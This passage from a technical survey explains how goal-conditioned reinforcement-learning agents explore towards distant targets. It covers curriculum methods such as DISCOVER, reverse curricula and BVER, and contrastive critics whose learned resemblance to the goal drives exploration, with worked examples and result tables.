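which is positive only if α is below one half. The route takes on the order of *D*/κ′ strides. Before each one, the agent has to find a goal that is nearly as good as the best one available. By a standard result on choosing between options whose payoffs are linear in known features, this takes on the order of *d*²/((1 − 2α)κ′)² successes. Each success takes up to 1/α episodes on average. Multiplying the three quantities gives the bound.

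Doubling the distance doubles the bound but multiplies the volume of a six-dimensional ball by 64. The bound is lowest at α ≈ 0.12, close to the values the tuning rule produced in the experiments.

The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. It assumes that after commanding a goal *g*, the agent observes the true value of α*V**(*s*₀, *g*) + (1 − α)*V**(*g*, *g**), apart from random noise. The agent can learn the first part by travelling to *g* and counting its steps. The second part is the distance from *g* to a target the agent has never reached. With a yes-or-no reward, the recorded reward for that target is −1 at every step, wherever the agent goes. The theorem therefore assumes that the agent can generalise from nearer goals well enough to tell which ones lead towards the target. Diaz-Bone and colleagues acknowledge that without this generalisation, the agent may never reach the target.

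The fixed rate of expansion is also a strong assumption. Once the agent has commanded a goal, every goal within κ′ steps of it must become achievable, everywhere and throughout training. If one move on the route, such as getting a key into a lock, succeeds by accident once in 1,000 episodes, the assumption fails at α = 0.1. A looser version of the theorem allows *K* episodes for each commanded goal, which multiplies the bound by *K*. For the key, *K* would have to be about 105. If crossing a gap takes a long run of lucky guesses, *K* grows exponentially with the length of that run, as the number of episodes does in blind search.

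The bound can still depend on the volume through *d*. Any value function is linear if every goal has its own feature, but then *d* is the number of goals, and the bound contains *d*². The theorem helps only where a few features are enough to describe the distances, and it assumes that the agent knows these features in advance. A neural network has to learn them from targets that partly consist of its own estimates.

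### Mazes, ants and arms

The experiments are a better reason to take DISCOVER seriously. Diaz-Bone and colleagues compared it with four other rules: always commanding the target, choosing uniformly among achieved goals, MEGA, and a version of DISCOVER without relevance. The tasks were point mazes, mazes for the four-legged robot, and an arm that had to move a cube to a target, sometimes past obstacles. Each task had an easier and a harder version, with ten runs per method. DISCOVER was the fastest to learn to reach the target, and its lead was largest in the harder versions.

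On the arm, always commanding the target, with no curriculum, did better than some of the undirected rules. The cube can go almost anywhere, so under those rules the arm spent its practice on positions that had nothing to do with the task.

The most direct test of the volume argument used random point mazes in two to six dimensions. The undirected rules eventually solved the two-dimensional mazes, but above three dimensions they never reached 10% success within 50 million steps. DISCOVER reached that level in up to six dimensions. Direction should help most in these mazes because every dimension of the state is also a dimension of the goal.

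A rough sense of direction is enough to guide the agent, at least in the mazes Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested. They replaced the critics' estimate of relevance with the straight-line distance to the target, then shifted the target's position at random before each choice. Even with substantial noise, the agent solved mazes that it couldn't solve with the undirected rules. Because the test used a hand-made distance, it doesn't show that critics can supply a rough direction.

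Another test, in the harder ant maze, compared the learned relevance with two substitutes, the straight-line distance and a critic already trained on a point maze with the same layout. Both made exploration only marginally faster, so the agent had apparently learned most of the direction on its own. Its choice of goals is consistent with this, since it explored in all directions at first and then concentrated on the region that led to the target.

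Finally, they tried standard methods that don't command intermediate goals, some of them with curiosity rewards for unfamiliar experience. None reached the target, even in the easier versions, though the methods with curiosity rewards explored faster than the others. These methods also lacked a goal-conditioned policy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of goals.

### Starting next to the target

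Even when the goal is far from the usual start, an agent that starts beside it will often reach it by accident. Training can begin there and move the start farther away as the agent improves. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020), a survey, traces this idea to "learning from easy missions", a method that estimated how close a robot was to its goal from how large the goal looked in the camera image.

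If the agent in the coded corridor could start anywhere, it would begin in cell 19, where one guess in two is right. Once it knew that move, it would start in cell 18, and so on. Learning the whole code would take about 40 episodes, as many as growing the reachable region from the front. The goal would be cell 20 every time, so the network wouldn't have to generalise from one goal to another.

Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a general algorithm. The designer supplies one state in which the task is complete. The program then repeats these steps:

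1. It resets the simulator to a current starting state and takes up to 50 random actions, collecting the states along the way. It does this until it has 10,000 states, and keeps 200 of them at random.
2. It adds 100 starting states from earlier rounds, to limit forgetting.
3. It trains the policy from these 300 states.
4. It keeps the states from which the agent succeeds between 10% and 90% of the time, and uses them for the next round.

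The random actions matter because changing an arm's joint angles directly, even slightly, could put the arm inside the table. A state reached by taking actions in the simulator is always physically possible.

Florensa and colleagues tested the method on two mazes and on two tasks for a simulated seven-joint arm: sliding a ring down a tight peg, and inserting and turning a key. The comparison agent started from states spread over the whole area around the goal. In the ring task, it succeeded from about 10% of the test states, fewer than the 14% in which the ring was already on the peg. In the key task, it succeeded from 2%. The states it succeeded from were all very close to the goal. With the reverse curriculum, the agent also succeeded from many distant states. Without the filter in step 4, it learned more slowly but still beat the comparison agent.

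Easier starts can still help an agent that uses hindsight relabelling. Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Per-Context Reverse Curricula for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, tested lifting a block to targets in the air. An agent with relabelling had no success when it always began from the normal start. When some training episodes began further along in the task, it learned to succeed every time from the normal start. If an agent never grasps the block, it never carries it, so there are no carrying attempts to relabel.

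Aphale and Singh also found that different tasks need different schedules. They trained one agent to push an object and to place one on a shelf. With a single schedule for withdrawing the easier starts, the agent's final success rate on the shelf task was zero. It was 61% when each combination of object and goal had its own schedule, which moved the start back after successes and forward again after failures.

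All of this requires a simulator that can restore arbitrary states, which is rarely possible on a physical robot. The volume problem also remains, because random walks from the target spread in every direction. Florensa and colleagues name this as a limitation for distant starts. When Pfammatter and colleagues ran the method on an arm that had to move a ring from one peg to another, the starting states spread into the empty space above the pegs instead of towards the first peg.

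### Growing from both ends

If two regions grow towards each other, each has to cover only half the distance. In *m* dimensions, two balls of radius *R*/2 together have 2 × (1/2)^*m* times the volume of one ball of radius *R*. This is a half in two dimensions, a quarter in three and 1/32 in six.

BVER, which Pfammatter and colleagues published in October 2026, trains a single policy on two kinds of episode. In one, the agent begins at the normal start and has to reach an intermediate goal. In the other, it begins at an intermediate state and has to reach the target. Random walks generate more of these intermediate goals and starting states, and BVER keeps the ones of medium difficulty, much as the reverse curriculum does.

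The program chooses where to begin each walk using a technique from robot motion planning. It picks a random point in the task space and starts from the nearest stored state. On a 20-metre line with stored states at 1, 2 and 3 metres, the state at 3 metres is nearest to every point beyond 2.5 metres, so 87.5% of the walks start there. Most walks therefore start from states at the edge of unexplored space. Half the time, the program replaces the random point with a state that the other side has already solved, so the two regions grow towards each other.

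Pfammatter and colleagues measured how many training iterations the agent needed for 75% success, on average over five runs:

| Task | Both ends | From the start only | From the target only |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped maze | 160 | 380 | 440 |
| N-shaped maze | 800 | 1,100 | never |
| large maze | 140 | 440 | 400 |
| moving a ring between pegs | 120 | never | never |
| climbing onto a 0.7 m box | 3,800 | never | 3,800 |
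| climbing down from a 0.7 m box | 400 | 600 | 2,800 |

In the box tasks, the better direction of growth depends on the physics. A four-legged robot that moves at random on top of a box soon falls off, but one on the ground never climbs up by accident. Growth from the top therefore works better, whether the top is the start or the target. With growth from both ends, the designer doesn't have to know in advance which direction is better.

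BVER also learned faster than the other methods that used no demonstrations, including the reverse curriculum, and was the only one of them to master the 0.7-metre box. It reached about 90% success on that box after 4,000 iterations, whereas two methods that started episodes along a recorded demonstration solved the task in about 1,600. On four terrains scanned from real places, BVER's success rate ranged from 60% to 91%, while an agent without a curriculum never succeeded on any of them.

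Without the pull between the two regions, the program needed up to 2.1 times as many iterations to solve the mazes. When it always aimed at the other region and never at random points, it needed up to 1.9 times as many, probably because the direct path often led into a wall.

Pfammatter and colleagues didn't compare BVER with DISCOVER. They tested BVER only in simulation, with goals in two or three dimensions and straight-line distance as the measure of nearness. The 32-fold saving in six dimensions is therefore a calculation that their experiments didn't test.

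### Search and demonstrations

*Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* describes SIERL, which needs no special resets. Like DISCOVER, it estimates the distance from the start to a candidate and from there to the main goal, and prefers candidates with a low total. It considers only state-action pairs the agent hasn't tried often. Among these, it favours the more familiar ones, so that the agent learns one region well before moving on. Once the agent reaches the chosen candidate, or sometimes as soon as it comes across a new state, it heads for the main goal.

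In three grid-world hallways, where the agent has to make 2, 4 or 6 precise moves in a row, SIERL found the goal in all ten runs. It did about as well as a novelty bonus and better than hindsight relabelling. In a world of four rooms, the novelty bonus was better at reaching the main goal, but SIERL reached randomly chosen goals better than every other method. When SIERL picked its frontier goals at random instead of by score, it did noticeably worse at the main goal in the four rooms. The score includes familiarity as well as the two costs, so this drop can't be attributed to direction alone.

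A demonstration can supply the direction without any estimate of distance. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* introduces Cago, a method that starts each episode where a recorded demonstration started. Cago counts how often the agent has come close to each recorded state and finds the last one with, for example, at least 100 visits. It then gives the agent a random state from nearby in the recording as its goal. If the demonstration has 200 steps and the agent regularly gets as far as step 80, the goal comes from between steps 60 and 100.

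With 10 to 20 demonstrations per task, Cago outperformed other demonstration-based methods on eleven simulated manipulation tasks, although one of those methods learned faster at first on the three tasks with a robot hand. Cago performed significantly worse when its goal was always the end of the demonstration, or when the goal moved forward on a fixed schedule. Matching the goal to what the agent could already do therefore helped even when demonstrations showed the route.

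### What each method has to be given

| Method | What points towards the target | Where episodes start | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DISCOVER | critics' estimates of distance | normal start | critics that generalise to an unreached target |
| reverse curriculum | nothing | any state | a state at the goal, roughly reversible moves |
| BVER | states solved from the other end | any state | a state at the goal, roughly reversible moves, a measure of distance |
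| SIERL | learned estimates of distance | normal start | visit counts for discrete states and actions |
| Cago | demonstrations | start of a demonstration | 10 to 20 demonstrations per task |

A method can also use both resets and demonstrations. *FlashRFCL* (2026), which combines reverse and forward curricula, assumes that a set of demonstrations is available. If the demonstrations supply the intermediate states, the program doesn't have to find them with random walks.

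In the coded corridor, for example, a reverse curriculum needs to get from cell 20 back to cell 19, but no action leads there, because a wrong move returns the agent to cell 0. The random walks would therefore restart at cell 0 and almost never produce a state near the target. On the forgiving line, where a wrong move sends the agent back only one cell, the same walks would find cell 19 at once. One recorded run to cell 20 would solve the problem in the coded corridor too, since the run contains every cell on the way and the correct move in each.

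## When the agent is only ever sent to one hard goal

Most of the methods so far give the agent easier goals or easier starting points before it has to reach the target. Liu and colleagues used neither. They gave the agent the same hard goal in every training episode, such as a peg sitting in its hole, and the agent still learned to reach it. They had expected this to fail because the agent's value estimates for the goal are meaningless until it first reaches that goal, and because nothing in the algorithm rewards exploration. Whether this works depends on how the critic learns.

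### A critic that learns by comparison

Contrastive reinforcement learning, which Wang and colleagues also used, trains the critic to pick out which state the agent really reached later:

1. The program draws a recorded state *s* and action *a* from the replay buffer.
2. It picks a state that the agent reached later in the same episode, usually one not far ahead. This is the positive example.
3. It takes the later states that belong to other recorded moves as negative examples. In a batch of 256 moves, each move has one positive and 255 negatives.
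4. The critic's two networks output vectors of 64 numbers, φ(*s*, *a*) for the state and action and ψ(*g*) for a possible goal *g*. The critic's score is their inner product, φ(*s*, *a*)·ψ(*g*), which multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results.
5. Training changes both networks so that the positive example *g*⁺ scores higher than the negatives.

The loss for one move is

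$$-\log \frac{e^{\phi(s,a)\cdot\psi(g^+)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\phi(s,a)\cdot\psi(g_j)}},$$

where the sum covers the positive and all the negatives. If the positive scores 2 and three negatives score 0, the fraction is 0.71 and the loss is 0.34. A small extra penalty keeps the overall size of the scores in check.

With enough training, the score approaches the logarithm of a ratio. The numerator is how likely the agent is to be at *g* soon after taking *a* in *s*, and the denominator is how likely it is to be there on average. If the action makes the agent four times as likely as average to be at *g*, the score is log 4, or about 1.39.

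The positive examples are relabelled goals, much like those of the "future" rule, but the program never computes a reward, so it needs no tolerance. Each batch also trains the critic on many goals. Pairing each of its 256 moves with each of its 256 later states gives 65,536 scores from only 512 vectors. Matthews and colleagues describe this as an efficient many-goals update.

The actor learns to choose high-scoring actions and gets a bonus for randomness. Its training goals are also later states from the buffer, so the agent has a single goal only while it collects experience. Until the first success, neither the critic nor the actor has trained on the target, so the agent extrapolates from other goals when it is sent there.

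### Skills before the first success

Liu and colleagues tested this on the three robot-arm tasks and the spiral maze in which a random policy never succeeded. Averaged over five runs, the first success came after this many episodes:

| Task | Episodes until the first success |
|---|---|
| putting a lid on a box | 3,197 |
| moving a block into a bin | 9,329 |
| spiral maze | 11,724 |
| inserting a peg into a hole | 15,895 |

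They compared the single-goal agent with one that used the same learner but practised on goals chosen by people, from easy ones up to the target. The single-goal agent had a considerably higher success rate in all four tasks. When they replaced the target in the spiral with an easy goal near the start, the two agents learned about equally well.

This is evidence against a fixed mix of easy and hard goals, but the comparison didn't include rules that adapt the goals to the agent's ability, such as MEGA or DISCOVER. Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that DISCOVER learned faster than an agent always sent to the target. Their critics learned from rewards, so the two results are compatible.

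On all three arm tasks, the agent first learned to move its hand, then to nudge and slide the object, and finally to pick it up. This order is expected, since a robot must reach a block before it can lift it. More surprisingly, the agent kept trying new things without a reward or a novelty bonus. It punched the lid over and pushed the block far away, though the task required neither. The number of different places it had moved the object to kept rising until the agent succeeded reliably, then began to level off.

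The critic's vectors changed in a similar order. In the lid task, Liu and colleagues shifted one part of the state at a time and measured how far φ moved. Early in training, the vectors responded more to the lid's position on the table, and later they responded more to its height.

The trained policies could do more than follow one path. The single-goal agent could also reach many of the easier goals, especially on the lid and peg tasks, although it had never been sent to them. When Liu and colleagues moved the object by up to 5 cm along each axis, the single-goal agent did better than the agent with graded goals in three of four tests. Different runs also found different solutions. In the bin task, one policy pushed the block against the wall and flicked it across, while another picked it up and gently dropped it.

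### Which parts are necessary

Commanding one hard goal doesn't work with every learner. Liu and colleagues tried it with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard off-policy method, using sparse rewards, sparse rewards with hindsight relabelling, and dense rewards. They also tried RIS, which trains the policy with imagined subgoals halfway to the target. These methods rarely reached the target, except for RIS in the spiral.

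The single-goal agent outperformed the agent with graded goals only when the critic represented states and goals as separate vectors. When a single network took the state, action and goal together and output one score, the single-goal agent did worse, so using a neural network is not enough by itself. Both agents used smaller batches in this test because the combined network needed more memory.

In a third test, Liu and colleagues checked whether the agent did well simply because it specialised in its one goal. They trained the actor only on that goal instead of on many, and the agent did worse on the bin task. Training the actor on many goals therefore helps, even when the agent is only ever sent to one.

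### Resemblance to the goal as a reward

Liu and colleagues couldn't explain why the agent explores. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed a mechanism in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*. They measure the similarity between the vectors of a state *s* and the target *g* as ψ(*s*)·ψ(*g*), which runs from −1 to 1 because they scale all vectors to length 1.

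Their first theorem says that the actor behaves as if resemblance were its reward. It assumes that φ(*s*, *a*) equals the average vector of the states that follow. The critic's score for the target is then

$$\phi(s,a)\cdot\psi(g) = \mathbb{E}[\psi(s_f)]\cdot\psi(g) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}\big[\psi(s_t)\cdot\psi(g)\big],$$

where *s_f* is a randomly drawn later state. Apart from the constant factor, the right-hand side is an ordinary return with a reward of ψ(*s_t*)·ψ(*g*) at every step. This reward is dense, and it exists before the agent has ever reached the target. It may have nothing to do with where the target is, but it gives the agent somewhere to go.

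Bastankhah and colleagues justify the assumption in two cases: when the vectors are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere (up to a factor that doesn't affect which action is best), and when different episodes share no states. Both cases describe a critic that has finished learning from its data, but the agent explores while the critic is still changing. The theorem therefore approximates what happens early in training.

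The second theorem concerns a region that doesn't contain the target. It assumes that:

- all the vectors start with the same component in the direction of ψ(*g*), plus independent random noise
- ψ(*g*) stays fixed, and the target never occurs in the data
- the vectors have many dimensions, the batches are large and the learning steps are small

Under these assumptions, repeated updates almost certainly bring the resemblance of every visited state to zero. A component that all states share doesn't help the critic tell them apart. Since each vector has a fixed length, training gradually replaces this component with components that do help.

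The actor therefore heads for states that resemble the target, and training makes the states it visits resemble the target less. Once the agent reaches the target, the target becomes a positive example for the states on the way, so training makes those states resemble it more. Bastankhah and colleagues observe this increase in experiments but have no theorem for it.

### Four states through ten updates

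Suppose each state has a single vector of length 1, and states A, B, C and D each have a score of 0.8 with the target. The remaining parts of their vectors are perpendicular to one another, so the score between any two of these states is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. In one failed episode the agent goes from A to B, and in another it goes from C to D.

Bastankhah and colleagues use a version of the loss that compares possible origins of a later state. For B, it should favour A over C, and for D it should favour C over A. All the scores are equal at first, so each origin has a probability of one half. With an exaggerated step size of 1, the update for A is

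$$\psi(A) \leftarrow \psi(A) + \tfrac12\,\psi(B) - \tfrac12\,\psi(D).$$

B and D resemble the target equally, so the added terms cancel in that direction. They don't cancel in other directions, so the vector grows to a length of 1.09. Scaling it back to length 1 shrinks every component, including the one towards the target, which falls from 0.80 to 0.74. The score between A and B rises from 0.64 to 0.85, and the score between A and D falls to 0.24.

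| State | Start | After 1 update | After 5 | After 10 | After a success from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.09 | −0.34 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

If the vectors are stored in a table, a state the agent has never visited keeps its 0.80, so after a few failures the agent prefers such states. For the last column, the agent goes from A to the target, and the next update uses that pair together with C and D, with the target's vector held fixed. A's resemblance rises sharply, and C's becomes negative because the update trains the critic to identify A, not C, as the origin of the target.

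In the example, only the rescaling lowers the resemblance. The original algorithm of Liu and colleagues doesn't rescale its vectors, so the proof doesn't directly explain their results. The theory also doesn't explain why, in their test, an actor trained only on the target did worse than one trained on many goals, since the actor trained only on the target should follow the reward in the first theorem most closely.

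### The same exploration without a neural network

To find out whether the exploration depends on neural networks, Bastankhah and colleagues built a version without them. They tested it on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With three disks, the puzzle has 27 states. A table stores a vector of 16 numbers for each state, and the agent favours moves to states whose vectors resemble the target's.

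The agent explored effectively and solved the puzzle. Before it first reached the target, the states it visited most came to resemble the target less than other states did, but afterward they resembled it more. The same happened with four and five disks. This agent had one large advantage, because the program told it where every move would lead. Bastankhah and colleagues say an agent could learn this instead.

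They then replaced the vectors with a lookup table with a separate number for each pair of states, and trained it with the same contrastive loss. This agent needed about 100 times as many samples to find the target, and its success rate stayed low. This is because the table's number for a state and the target changes only when the target occurs in the data, so failed episodes don't change it. With vectors, any update that separates a state from other states also changes how similar it is to the target.

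Bastankhah and colleagues call the vectors low-rank representations, because a few numbers per state determine the scores for all pairs of states. Schaul and colleagues represented their grid of values the same way, but this couldn't help with a goal whose column was empty. Here the target's column is also empty before the first success, but the agent only needs the resemblance to decrease in places it has already visited, not correct values for the target.

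### Planted and imaginary goals

If resemblance drives the agent, changing it should change where the agent goes. Bastankhah and colleagues tested this in a maze with four rooms, using the standard algorithm with neural networks. When they gave a patch in one room the same vector as the target, the agent visited that room much more often. It often detoured to the patch even when it went on to reach the real target. When they gave all the states in a room the opposite vector, −ψ(*g*), the agent avoided the room and found another way to the target.

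The experimenters also moved the agent's starting position closer to the target partway through training. The agent went to the nearest region that resembled the target, even when the path to the target itself was shorter. These interventions are stronger evidence than the correlations in the Tower of Hanoi, because they changed the resemblance directly without changing the maze.

In another experiment, the table-based agent had an imaginary goal, a random vector that belonged to no state in the maze. All the states resembled this goal at first, but the resemblance then fell room by room, in the order the agent visited them. Once the agent had covered the whole maze, no state attracted it any more, and it wandered at random.

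Liu and colleagues had seen something different when they commanded an impossible goal in a maze. Their agent tried to reach it, got stuck and explored little. This may be because they used a neural network, in which updates for nearby states also change the vector of the impossible goal. The second theorem assumes that this vector stays fixed.

Bastankhah and colleagues also compared training on the single goal with training on a new random goal in every episode. With random goals, the resemblance stayed slightly higher in some small areas, and the agent often got trapped there. But these goals were random vectors, not places the agent had reached or nearly reached, so the result doesn't count against the selection rules in the earlier sections.

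### What spreads to nearby states

An agent sent to only one goal can explore with a critic that is wrong about that goal. The earlier argument about generalisation instead assumed a critic that is accurate for goals the agent has reached and roughly right for their neighbours. The single-goal agent's critic is at first too optimistic almost everywhere, and each failed visit corrects its estimates. Bastankhah and colleagues compare this to R-MAX, a classical method that assumes the highest possible reward in every state until the agent has tried it. The table-based agents of Koenig and Simmons search in much the same way.

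This kind of search suits the coded corridor because the agent only has to remember which move has failed, not extrapolate the correct one. Suppose the agent tries "left" in cell 5 and lands back in cell 0. In a table of vectors, the vector for "left" becomes less similar to the target while the vector for the untried "right" stays the same, so the agent soon tries "right".

On a robot arm, the agent needs a network instead of a table. Bastankhah and colleagues expect the network to help mainly by generalizing from failed searches. If a region doesn't contain the target, the states next to it would also lose their resemblance to the target, so the agent could skip them. But the same generalization could make the agent skip the one doorway that leads to the target, along with the dead ends around it.

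They tested whether the network version avoids an exhaustive search by adding irrelevant information to the four-room maze. The comparison agent learned with PPO and received a novelty bonus. The table gives the share of the state space that each agent visited in 300,000 steps:

| Maze | Single goal | Novelty bonus |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 90% | 82% |
| one room adds a random number to the state | 36% | 91% |
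| extra direction of movement that doesn't matter | 40% | 65% |

The single-goal agent wasted less effort, but its search was still broad. In the last maze, it visited about 530 of 1,331 cells, although the start and the target are in the same 121-cell layer. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the network, because failures spread to neighbouring states in every version.

At least in small worlds, this kind of exploration therefore depends on a representation in which learning about one pair of states changes the scores for others, rather than on neural networks themselves. Network design can still determine how far the agent gets. Wang and colleagues found large gains from deeper networks with the same type of learner. Princeton University's *Self-supervision unlocks depth scaling in reinforcement learning* reports that in one maze, simulated humanoids with networks of at least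 256 layers learned to catapult themselves over a wall instead of walking round it.

### Later results and harder tasks

Park, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*, repeated the single-goal test with a four-legged robot in two mazes, always placing the goal at the most distant point. Ordinary contrastive learning and L3P, a method that plans routes between learned landmarks, had some success. The other three comparison methods, including SAC with hindsight relabelling, never succeeded. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* reports similar exploration by teams of agents, which tried out ways of coordinating in tasks where the alternative methods never succeeded.

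These results make it unlikely that the original finding was specific to its four tasks. But they aren't independent replications, because Benjamin Eysenbach co-authored both papers, as well as the original study and the work on its mechanism.

In *Scaling the Horizon of Contrastive Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Cho and colleagues let an agent move blocks by applying forces to them directly, without a robot arm. Ordinary contrastive learning couldn't stack three or more blocks. When the agent had to control every small movement, the blocks moved so slowly that the critic could identify the positive example nearly every time from straight-line distance alone. It could therefore do well in training without learning which actions were useful.

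Harder comparisons solved this problem where deeper networks hadn't. Yan and colleagues drew several pairs of moves and later states from each episode, so the critic also had to distinguish between moments of the same episode. With one or two pairs per episode, the agent stacked four blocks in under 20% of attempts. Success rose substantially with six pairs and further with 12. Combined with less randomness in the actor, the harder comparisons let the agent stack four blocks even when it controlled every small movement, a setting in which neither ordinary contrastive learning nor PPO made any progress. Once the comparisons were harder, deeper networks helped with some of the hardest tasks, though they also made training less stable.

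Park, Son and colleagues went back to intermediate goals with C-Slerp, a method that calculates waypoints between the vectors of the current state and the goal. It sends the agent to the farthest waypoint that the critic rates as reachable. It also estimates how many waypoints the remaining task needs, typically using fewer as the agent gets closer to the goal. In the two single-goal mazes, C-Slerp had a higher success rate than ordinary contrastive learning.

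With this method, the agent learned to build a tower of eight cubes. It made little progress when Park, Son and colleagues removed the waypoints and always gave it the finished tower as its goal, or when they fixed the number of waypoints in advance. On a task this long, the agent needed easier goals along the way, but the program could calculate them from the vectors the critic had already learned, so nobody had to supply them.
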